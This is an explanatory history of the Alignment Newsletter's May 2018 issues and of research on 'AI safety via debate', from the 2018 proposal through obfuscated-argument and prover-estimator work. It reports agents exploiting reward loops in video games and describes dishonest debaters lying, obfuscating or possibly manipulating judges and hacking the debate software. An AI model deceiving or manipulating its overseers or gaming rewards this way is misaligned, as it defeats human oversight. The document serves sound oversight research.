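# The Alignment Newsletter in May 2018 and its coverage of "AI safety via debate"

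## The newsletter and its four issues of May 2018

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah sent the first issue on 9 April 2018 and the last in July 2022. In each issue he listed new papers, blog posts and news items, and summarized and gave his opinion of those he thought worth the space. Issues 5 to 8 came out in May 2018. The work they covered most often was *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge.

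Shah was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he created the newsletter, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. He worked at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he says he built systems that can learn to assist a person without initially knowing what that person wants. CHAI incubated the newsletter during 2018, according to its *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

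His main aim was to tell alignment researchers what they should read, including work from neighboring fields that they might not otherwise follow. He also wanted to read many papers for his own benefit. An issue took him about fifteen hours, but he later estimated that in the early months only four or five of those were extra, since he would have done the rest of the reading anyway.

Shah was also fairly new to AI safety. According to his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he had worked on it for about a year and a half by the spring of 2019, so he was about seven months into the field when he wrote the May 2018 issues. He thought his views in that period were probably still changing wildly every couple of months. He warned readers against treating the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, because when a paper left him lukewarm, talking with its authors almost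 always raised his opinion of it. His verdicts from May 2018 are therefore best read as the first impressions of someone who read very widely.

### The format

*The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018) is a simple example of the format. It listed eight items, starting with a single "highlight", Shah's label for what he most wanted researchers to read that week. He sorted the rest by research area, under headings such as "Scalable oversight", "AI strategy and policy" and "Deep learning". A full entry gave the title and author, a summary of a paragraph or two, and a separate paragraph beginning "My opinion". Only two items had full entries. A third, about a self-driving car service in Texas, had a summary but no opinion, and the other five were just titles with links.

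That ratio was not unusual. In issue 8 Shah summarized eight items, left seventeen as bare titles, and for three more referred readers to Import AI, Jack Clark's general AI newsletter. A bare title shows that Shah thought the work relevant enough to list, but not how good he thought it was. Many readers probably never opened the links.

Shah considered the opinions the most important part. People who write papers believe in their own ideas and present them that way, so an outside researcher's comment helps readers put the work in context. Issue 7, for example, covered a study by Lydia Liu and colleagues of a bank that approves loans by credit score. Researchers usually define fairness in that setting as some kind of parity between groups. Liu and colleagues also modeled what happens after the decision, when the bank makes a profit or a loss and the applicants' scores rise or fall, and they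 found that the standard fairness criteria can lead to worse outcomes. Shah's opinion connected this to alignment through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. "Fairness" had served as a stand-in for "good for disadvantaged groups", but optimizing for it did not always help them.

The summaries were often thin in 2018. In his retrospective, Shah distinguished "advertisements", which give a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to open it, from "explanations", which teach the insight that made the results possible. He had moved from advertisements toward explanations over the years. In issue 8, he gave up on summarizing one philosophical post by Paul Christiano and told readers to read it.

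Shah sent the newsletter by email and also posted the issues on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research appeared. The May issues are also on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work that opened later in the newsletter's first year. Every item also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah came to think of as the real product, with the weekly email as its changelog.

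### Ideas the issues took for granted

Shah wrote mostly for technical safety researchers and did not explain their shared vocabulary. A few ideas recur throughout the May issues.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself so as to collect more. The number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. If $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, training pushes the system toward behavior that makes the expected total

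$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible. Nothing in that expression refers to what the designer meant. Issue 8 had a small example of the consequences: OpenAI had released a tool for training agents on more than a thousand old video games, and in two of them, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, agents found endless loops that kept paying out reward.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes how a person behaves and looks for a reward function $R$ that would explain the behavior, instead of writing $R$ by hand. A machine can then work toward the inferred goal or use it to predict what the person will do next.

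Another alternative to hand-written rewards is to have people judge the system's behavior and train it on their judgments. This works as long as they can tell good behavior from bad. Most people can see whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but very few could say whether a hundred thousand lines of code contain a deliberate security hole. Irving and colleagues started from the problem that human feedback can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. A system trained on such feedback learns to produce work that looks right to its supervisor, which may be very different from work that is right once the system is skilled enough.

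Christiano's answer was iterated distillation and amplification, or amplification for short. A person facing a hard question breaks it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. The next version of the AI learns to imitate the person and helpers working together, then becomes the helper in the following round. This is meant to keep the supervisor ahead of the system being trained, because the supervisor can use earlier versions of that system. Debate addresses the same difficulty by giving each debater an opponent with a motive to expose its mistakes to the judge.

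### The four issues

| Issue | Date | Highlights | Also in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 May 2018 | *AI safety via debate*, by Irving and colleagues | A long issue: seven minutes' reading by LessWrong's estimate, against two for issue 6 |
| 6 | 14 May 2018 | A LessWrong user's account of playing debate games | Christiano's open question about "daemons", parts of a trained system with goals of their own |
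| 7 | 21 May 2018 | Eliezer Yudkowsky's challenges to amplification; OpenAI's "AI and Compute"; an interview with Allan Dafoe on AI policy | Career advice for safety researchers, fairness in lending, tech companies' ethics boards, an interview with Judea Pearl on causality |
| 8 | 28 May 2018 | Solving the Rubik's Cube without human knowledge; inferring people's mistaken beliefs from their behavior | Henry Kissinger on the dangers of AI, proving properties of trained systems, inverse reinforcement learning with partly hidden behavior |

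Issue 9 is dated 4 June and so falls just outside the month.

The highlights included work on AI capabilities as well as alignment, such as the Rubik's Cube paper and "AI and Compute", a short analysis by Dario Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI. They found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom.

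Shah's summary also covered the reasons. Researchers first moved training onto graphics processors (GPUs), without much interest in scale. Between 2014 and 2016 they began to use many processors at once, but ran into a limit at around a hundred. When that many machines update the same network in parallel, some compute their corrections from a version that others have already changed, and these stale corrections stop helping. Later methods, including very large batches of training data and automated searches over network designs, got past the limit.

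A doubling time of 3.5 months means almost elevenfold growth a year. Over six full years, that is between 20 and 21 doublings, or a factor of roughly 1.6 million. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of eight over the same period. OpenAI's headline figure was lower, at 300,000, because its comparison ran from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which were only a little over five years apart.

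Shah had known that compute was growing quickly, but he found this rate huge and saw no reason to expect the growth to stop. It has continued, though it seems to have slowed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the doubling time for notable AI models at about five months, or a little more than fivefold growth a year. Six years at that pace would multiply compute by about 22,000. The comparison is loose because OpenAI counted only the largest runs, while Stanford counted a broader set of models. Some of the early growth also could not be repeated, because AlexNet had trained on only two graphics cards, which left a great deal of room to grow just by buying more. Anyone who had extended the 3.5-month doubling time to the present would have greatly overestimated the growth in compute.

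Shah also noticed that deep reinforcement learning hardly appeared in the data, apart from game-playing projects such as AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's Dota system. DQN, the program that had learned to play Atari games, was two orders of magnitude below every other point. He wondered what reinforcement learning might solve with as much computation as AlphaGo had used.

### Readers

The four May issues seem to have drawn little response on LessWrong. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the LessWrong index of the whole series, lists issues 5 to 8 with a score of 8 and no comments each. Issues 2, 4, 9 and 11 have the same score, which suggests that hardly anyone voted on them. The works that Shah covered drew more discussion. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, shows 70 comments under Christiano's question about daemons, 14 under a link to OpenAI's debate post, and 12 under the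 account of playing debate games that Shah highlighted in issue 6.

Forum comments were a poor gauge, though, because most readers were on the mailing list. The first issue went to Shah himself and one test recipient. The newsletter had 238 subscribers by issue 4, at the end of April, and 328 by issue 14, in July, so the May issues went to a number in between. In the first year, about half of the recipients typically opened an issue. That makes well over a hundred readers a week in May 2018. Shah estimated that one or two hundred technical and policy researchers in the field were likely to subscribe.

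The newsletter's readership grew in bursts when people with an audience recommended it. A tweet by the policy researcher Miles Brundage in July 2018 brought 112 subscribers within a week. In October, Rosie Campbell, who worked with Shah at CHAI, praised its "thoughtful opinions" in *Ai Newsletters* (2018), and another 36 people signed up.

When Shah reviewed the first year in April 2019, the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and he did not know who most of them were. Of 25 he picked at random, six were researchers with no public sign of interest in AI risk, four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and five he could not easily find. He received only about one comment on the content every three or four weeks, so he remained unsure what readers got out of it. He also considered one way the newsletter might do harm. If nearly everyone in a small field reads the same digest,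 they may all adopt a belief because it appeared there, then grow more confident when they see that everyone else holds it too. Shah thought the risk was low because he covered so many ideas that few of them would stick. It was presumably even lower in May 2018, when the newsletter had a few hundred subscribers.

The list kept growing without any publicity. In his April 2021 retrospective, Shah counted 2,443 subscribers, about 39% of whom opened a given issue. The total was above 2,600 by May 2022, according to the EA Forum entry. In September 2019, CHAI announced that the newsletter had eight active summarizers, who could choose to be paid. By 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah was writing most of the content himself. He covered fewer papers at greater length and chose them more by his own view of what mattered.

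Shah stopped writing the newsletter in 2022. No issue appeared for more than five months after issue 171 in January. On 5 July, in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition that Robert Miles recorded, Shah apologized for the hiatus, saying that he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He planned to continue, though not necessarily every week. The last issue, number 173, followed on 21 July, with highlights on new language models from DeepMind, where Shah by then worked.

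## The debate proposal and how the newsletter presented it

*AI safety via debate* came out five days before Shah sent issue 5. Irving and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems whose answers may have flaws that a person would miss. A second system could point out the flaws, but the person might also miss errors in its criticism, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Debate lets this exchange continue until a person can settle the disagreement.

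### The game

In a debate, two agents see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to cover for the other.

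The agents learn by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go. Both debaters can be copies of the same network, so each faces a nearly random opponent early in training and a stronger one as the network improves. Since human verdicts are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict them and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can respond to a user's question without a debate by giving its opening answer, which ought to be one it could have defended.

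The paper's running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it sees no way to change the judge's mind with another statement. The judge's confidence does not determine when the debate ends, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

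Alice is not supposed to change her answer during the debate. If she responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination of the three, because Bali was enough to refute her original answer, Alaska. This rule would be odd in a conversation between friends, but in training it gives Alice a reason to open with Hawaii next time.

An agent may also argue that nobody can settle the question, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The judge should reward this only if the agent defends it successfully, because otherwise an agent could win any debate by answering "we can't know."

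### One line of argument for a whole tree

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might be true in some settings and false in others. If it was true, they hoped that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would get close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures, so developers could use debate without giving up performance.

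The assumption also explains how a short debate could be enough to answer a complicated question. If every statement has ten reasonable replies and a debate runs to six statements, there is a tree of a million possible debates, and the full reason for the right answer may depend on all of them. The judge sees only one, but it is informative because of how the debaters chose it. Bob wanted to win, so he presumably attacked Alice's position where he thought it weakest. If that attack fails, attacks elsewhere would probably have failed too.

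Go is similar. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but an amateur who watches two professionals play one full game can count the score and make a reasonable guess about which of them is stronger, without understanding the moves. This inference requires strong players, because the judge learns very little when a weak Bob fails to find a flaw.

### The complexity result

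Irving and colleagues made this argument precise by replacing the person with an algorithm $H$ that reads a question and some statements and outputs true or false. The debaters can use unlimited computation, but $H$ has to run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps can grow only as fast as a fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and not as fast as $2^n$.

If $H$ has to answer questions without help, it can handle problems in the class P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one agent proposes an answer and $H$ only checks it, $H$ can handle problems in NP. These are the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A large sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid is much easier than finding one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with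 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and problems like perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Debate with optimal play reaches PSPACE. When Alice speaks, she needs only one good statement, which logicians write as $\exists x$, "there is an $x$". When Bob replies, Alice's case has to survive anything he might say, which they write as $\forall y$, "for every $y$". A debate therefore tests whether a formula of this form is true:

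$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the question and the $x_i$ are the statements. Researchers already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with a number of turns polynomial in the question's length, so the paper's proof is only two sentences long.

A small example shows the division of labor. Alice claims that there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, both ($x$ or $y$) and ($x$ or not $y$) are true, where each variable is either true or false. Bob says the claim is false. Alice chooses $x$, Bob chooses $y$, and the judge evaluates the formula with those values. If Alice chooses $x$ = true, both parts are true whatever Bob chooses, so she wins. The judge has checked one of the four combinations of values. With a hundred variables there would be about $10^{30}$ combinations, and the judge would still check only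 one.

Alice could also lose by choosing $x$ = false. One of the brackets would then be false for either choice of $y$, and the judge would rule against a true claim, so the verdict is reliable only when the debaters play well.

A slightly different formula shows why the judge needs Bob. Suppose the claim is that there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$). This is false, because Bob can always copy Alice's value and make one bracket false. If Alice chose both values herself, she could present $x$ = true and $y$ = false, and a judge who only evaluated the brackets would see nothing wrong.

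The paper has a more natural example, counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge asks her to split the count, and she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. She splits that half into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again points to the second. Two more splits leave her claiming that 15 is prime. Apart from checking her addition, the judge only has to check that claim. Each split halves the range, so a range of $2^{100}$ numbers would take only a hundred splits.

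Irving and colleagues called all this an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. It also allows a suitable judge to be chosen for each problem, whereas human judges bring their own abilities and prejudices. Shah explained in issue 86 of the Alignment Newsletter that without optimal play, a dishonest debater may win with an argument too complicated for either side to understand. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), earlier work also had not analyzed how much of a debate the judge has to consult.

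The theorem shows that, in principle, an AI system with a weak supervisor is not limited to problems whose answers the supervisor can check directly. That was a good reason to try debate on people, but not a basis for predicting how the trial would go.

### Digits, cats and dogs

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in English, so Irving and colleagues used pictures. The debaters also needed an advantage over the judge, so the researchers gave them more information instead of more intelligence. The debaters saw an entire image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

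The judge was an image classifier that the researchers had trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen nonblack pixels. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated as more likely. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels. In one game, that player traced the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest player revealed pixels at the top right, which most 6s do not have.

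In the main version, the liar had to name a digit before the first move and stick to it. In a harder version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of games that the honest player won, averaged over who moved first. Debate helped in every case, but the commitment mattered so much that the honest player won more often with four pixels and a commitment than with six pixels and none. This fits the theory, since a liar who has to stick to one story gives the honest player less to refute. Moving second was also an advantage. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0% when moving first.

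Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably responsible. The easiest way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show a black spot where an 8 would have a white line, and the players could not reveal black pixels.

Both debaters in the experiment were search programs that did no learning. They explored ten thousand continuations before each move and could consult the judge without limit. The results therefore suggest that the honest side wins when both sides play this particular game well, which is a version of the central assumption. They give no evidence about whether self-play training would produce honest debaters, or about how people would judge them.

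OpenAI released a website where people can play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which animal it shows. The debaters can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles to mark parts of the picture. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game, and that pixel is always genuine.

Being able to reveal only one pixel is less limiting than it sounds. Suppose Alice says a certain spot is green. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that spot and win, so if he doesn't, he more or less concedes that she is right. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the image shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit his earlier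 ones, until he and Alice disagree about a single pixel, which she reveals.

OpenAI staff played the game informally. In the blog post accompanying the paper, Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win, even though they usually gave the liar time to think by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information. They gave no win rates and left formal experiments for later.

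### Ten reasons it might fail

Irving and colleagues spent about five pages on ten possible problems, and several of the hardest concern the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, so a debater might win by opening with a falsehood that the judge believes. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or training the judges. They also noted that debaters would learn to reduce or exploit the judge's biases, which helps only if reducing a bias is easier than exploiting it.

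Judges might also fail to understand the debate. The paper describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the first mistake, and the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small inference. The judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the words mean. The authors expected this to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looked logical but was not. They wrote that it would be fine for a debate to end in an honest admission of ignorance, but that "successful lies could be disastrous".

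Even an unbiased judge who follows every step might not reward the best answer. Many conclusions rest on a large number of weak clues, but a debate examines only one line of argument. If the clues combine by simple addition, as in the prime-counting game, the debaters can narrow the dispute to the wrong entry. It is much less clear what they should do when the evidence fits together in a way nobody can formalize. Some debates might also never settle, because each new statement swings the judge to the other side. This would be easy to detect by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement.

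Three of the worries are about training. Learning to debate may take more capacity than learning to answer, which would make debate-trained systems weaker than their competitors. Real systems will only approximate optimal play, and nobody had shown that nearly optimal debaters are also nearly honest. Training could also cycle. Both agents could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter them, and then one could start lying again and win for a while.

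Random steps cause another problem. Repeated halving can check a long simulation whose steps follow fixed rules, because the judge eventually examines one step. If the steps are random, Alice can pick outcomes that are each plausible but absurd as a sequence, such as a hundred coin flips that all land heads. "AI safety via debate" leaves a general solution as an open problem.

A very capable debater might also manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, or break into the software that runs the debate. Keeping statements short should make manipulation harder, and the opponent can win by exposing the attempt. Finally, rewarding a superhuman system for being convincing seems close to training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues had tried to fix this, but their changes seemed to make things worse. For example, if both agents earned a reward for appearing honest, they could agree on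 a consistent set of lies.

### What issue 5 told its readers

Shah put the paper first among issue 5's three highlights. He had commented on early versions of debate before publication, and Irving and colleagues thanked him for this, but he did not mention it in the issue.

His two-paragraph summary began with the difficulty of overseeing a superintelligent system and compared debate with amplification. The idea for debate came out of an effort to understand amplification better. Both proposals, he wrote, give the human overseer an AI tool. In amplification, the tool solves subtasks. In debate, the AI argues against itself, and the human uses the arguments and counterarguments to judge whether an answer is correct.

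The second paragraph mostly urged people to read the paper, because Shah couldn't "possibly do it justice here". He guessed that readers already had an objection in mind, for example that people believe what they want to hear. He told them that "AI safety via debate" lists and analyzes ten such problems, but he didn't name the other nine.

In his opinion on the paper, Shah welcomed another approach that directly tackled the problem of defining a training signal (the feedback a system learns from) that "if optimized well would lead to an aligned AI". He thought that whether debate worked in practice depended on many empirical questions, and he was excited to see the experimental results. This was an accurate reading of the paper, and the condition "if optimized well" was important because "AI safety via debate" warned that training could be unsafe even if the debaters it eventually produced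 were aligned.

The summary left out most of what made the proposal distinctive. Shah mentioned an MNIST experiment but gave no results, and he did not mention the complexity theorem, the website or the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another highlight in the same issue, a paper on writing stories to match a series of photographs, got a fuller account of its method.

The most serious omission in issue 5 was the tree of arguments. In the paper, the judge hears one line of argument from this tree and relies on the debaters' rivalry to make it the decisive one. A reader of the newsletter could easily have pictured an ordinary debate instead, with a judge who weighs the case for both sides. A week later, in issue 6, Shah wrote that he had at first found it "quite unintuitive" how debate picks out a particular path, and that reading concrete examples would have helped.

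## First reactions to debate and what later tests found

"AI safety via debate" drew detailed criticism on LessWrong within days of its release. A user posted a link to the paper on 5 May 2018, and Vaniver and Gordon Worley published longer responses on 9 and 10 May, in time for issue 6 of the newsletter. They and the commenters raised several problems that researchers later encountered when testing debate.

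### The first ten days

Much of the discussion under the link was between Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the site, and Christiano and Irving, who co-wrote the paper. Christiano posted his own replies, but Irving had no account, so Dai posted Irving's answers.

Dai's sharpest objection concerned answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. The paper suggested that a debater could state her confidence in each piece, so that her opponent could attack only the overconfident claims. But an honest, well-calibrated debater, Alice, will still be overconfident about some points by chance. Her opponent, Bob, can pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one where she turns out to be furthest off. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some change to the rules could fix this.

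Dai also questioned the plan to keep statements short so that debaters could not manipulate the judge. In software, for example, explaining why a design is good takes much longer than showing that a program is small or fast, so short debates would favor small, fast programs. Irving agreed that there would be a bias but thought it might equally be toward answers people can be confident in. Christiano thought short statements would help against manipulation but wouldn't solve it, and said he was "not sold" on debate as a defense.

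Another commenter pointed out that two agents with the same public information can still end up with private knowledge. If Alice runs a long calculation before the debate and Bob doesn't, she can lie about the result.

Vaniver read a draft of the paper, then played OpenAI's cat-and-dog game several times, as debater and as judge. In one game, a player identified part of the picture as the animal's pupil and revealed a dark gray pixel there. The pixel was a little light for a pupil, but the player had said nothing false about its color. The opponent then revealed an adjacent pixel that was almost black and argued that this was the true pupil. Both pixels were genuine, and the judge had to decide how to interpret them.

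In another game, Vaniver truthfully argued that the picture showed a cat. He marked the colored patches on its coat and told the judge that the pattern was tortoiseshell, which dogs cannot have. This was strong evidence only if the judge already knew that or trusted him. He realized that he could have made up a similar fact about coats, and that his opponent could not have disproved it by pointing to a pixel.

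Vaniver concluded from games like these that a revealed pixel settles a dispute about what is in the picture, but not about what follows from it. Two AI advisers might agree on every measurement of a new drug but disagree about whether it will lengthen the patient's life. The judge might then need as much expertise as the advisers. He also worried that debaters could honestly disagree. In a game at his office, the picture was an ambiguous drawing, and no pixel could have shown whether it was a cat or a dog. One debater thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog, but each mistakenly thought they had the liar's role, so both argued against what they believed.

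Playing still made him more optimistic. When everyone had to talk quickly, the honest player could immediately point out the eyes, nose and ears, while the liar had to check whether each made-up detail would expose the lie. But he suspected that much of the success came from using toy examples, and he expected debate to play only a small part in alignment. A commenter replied that judges could insist on numerical color values and rule against anyone who offered a subjective impression, which would have helped with the gray pupil. The commenter agreed, though, that a judge needs some expertise to assess a disputed inference.

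Worley had already thought about a similar idea and did not expect debate to work. He was developing an alternative in which a single agent argues for a claim, then for its opposite, and then forms a third position that the evidence supports better. He objected that debaters cannot switch to a better answer partway through, though this matters less in training, where they can start with that answer next time. His other objection was harder to answer: human debaters often have good reason to lie, and he saw no compelling argument that a judge could reliably catch and punish lies.

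Shah made Vaniver's post the only highlight of issue 6 and listed Worley's by title alone. Readers who relied on the newsletter therefore heard from Vaniver, who had played the game and become more hopeful about debate, but not from Worley, who expected it to fail. Shah had not played the game himself and was interested in the strategies players had found. In his summary, he mentioned the worry about toy examples but left out the reason for it, which was Vaniver's distinction between facts and inferences.

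### Debates between people

On the day Vaniver's post appeared, Elizabeth Barnes gave a seminar at the University of Cambridge on the proposal by Irving and colleagues. In the second half of 2019 she worked with Irving and Christiano at OpenAI to test it on people. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued for different answers, one of them wrong, before a judge who didn't understand it.

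The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the bar high because, if the theory is right, honesty should have a clear, systematic advantage, not just a small statistical edge.

Free-form debates fell short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The debates often failed to narrow to the flaw in the liar's case, because liars pretended not to understand questions, asked new ones, and changed the subject. Liars could also frame the problem misleadingly and then make only true claims within that frame. The judge then had no false fact to catch, which was Vaniver's problem again.

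Barnes and colleagues responded by giving the debates a fixed structure. Both debaters simultaneously support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. They then select one disputed objection, and the next round covers only that objection. This made evasion harder, but liars began to exploit ambiguous wording. Shah gave an example in issue 86 of the Alignment Newsletter. A liar says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest player challenges the first half, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the honest player challenges the second, the liar lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine alone, but the liar has counted 5 twice.

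The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it was clear which claim the debate would focus on. The copy has to say whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5 without any information about which answer will help its side. Such copies are easy to make with AI debaters, but the human experiments had to approximate them. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes all of PSPACE and probably much more.

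The work made Shah more optimistic about debate. He thought the results were getting closer to the theoretical ideal, and that even messy problems such as ambiguity might have reasonable solutions. But the team had not solved the problem of arguments too complicated for either debater to understand.

### Obfuscated arguments

That problem turned out to be serious. Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a flaw. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaw is, so the honest one cannot point to it.

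Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Bob, who is honest, says that it has prime factors and cites a test that can show this without finding them. Alice says that it has none. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. If Alice splits her claims into smaller ranges, he has the same difficulty at every step. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always choose the right half to attack because he could count the primes in each.

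The judge can't solve this by checking steps at random. If an argument has a thousand steps and one flaw, checking ten steps gives a 1% chance of finding it. The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments that depend on every step, because honest arguments can look the same. One honest answer to a physics puzzle had about thirty claims when less than half of the argument had been written out.

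Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to recognize that kind of trick. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, the liar chooses a claim that sounds relevant and would support the wrong answer, but has only about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar then defends it with further claims of the same kind, and after enough repetitions has a supply of false but plausible claims that the opponent can't refute.

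This undercut the main theoretical reason for optimism, the PSPACE result, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class resembles NP, except that the judge may also make random checks, so debate loses most of its advantage over checking a written proof. They did not have a fix for this problem. Shah highlighted their post in issue 132 of the Alignment Newsletter.

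*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives debate rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. The rules also cover AI systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper had left open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then addressed obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability and no longer has to say which one is false. In the RSA example, he could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of about one half, which is enough to cast doubt on her conclusion. They proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using about as much computation as she does.

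An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Long chains of claims are often unstable. If a conclusion requires a thousand independent claims to be true, and each is 99.99% likely, the conclusion has about a 90% chance of being true. At 99.9% each, the chance falls to about 37%. A program that passes many overlapping tests gives Alice a better kind of argument, because no single test has to be decisive. She needs just one stable argument for her answer, but nobody has shown how often hard questions have one. If a true answer has only fragile arguments, the protocol can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. Theorists are still refining the approach, most recently in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

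### Hidden texts and harder questions

Once language models could argue in English, researchers could test Vaniver's suspicion about toy examples. Most began with reading comprehension. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge had to answer a question about the story without seeing it. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotes were real.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is therefore right 50% of the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) described an experiment for which his group hired half of New York University's debate team. Human judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

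In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same result with AI debaters. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, as Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, but that comparison was weak because the AI judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, including Michael, then trained a better-calibrated judge and used self-play to train a debater. They found that stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts.

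All of these tests resemble the cat-and-dog game in that a verified quote, like a revealed pixel, gives the judge a fact that neither side can fake. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried debate with weaker language models as judges on tasks with no hidden text, such as graduate-level science questions, and did not get the same gains. Vaniver seems to have been largely right about where the early success came from.

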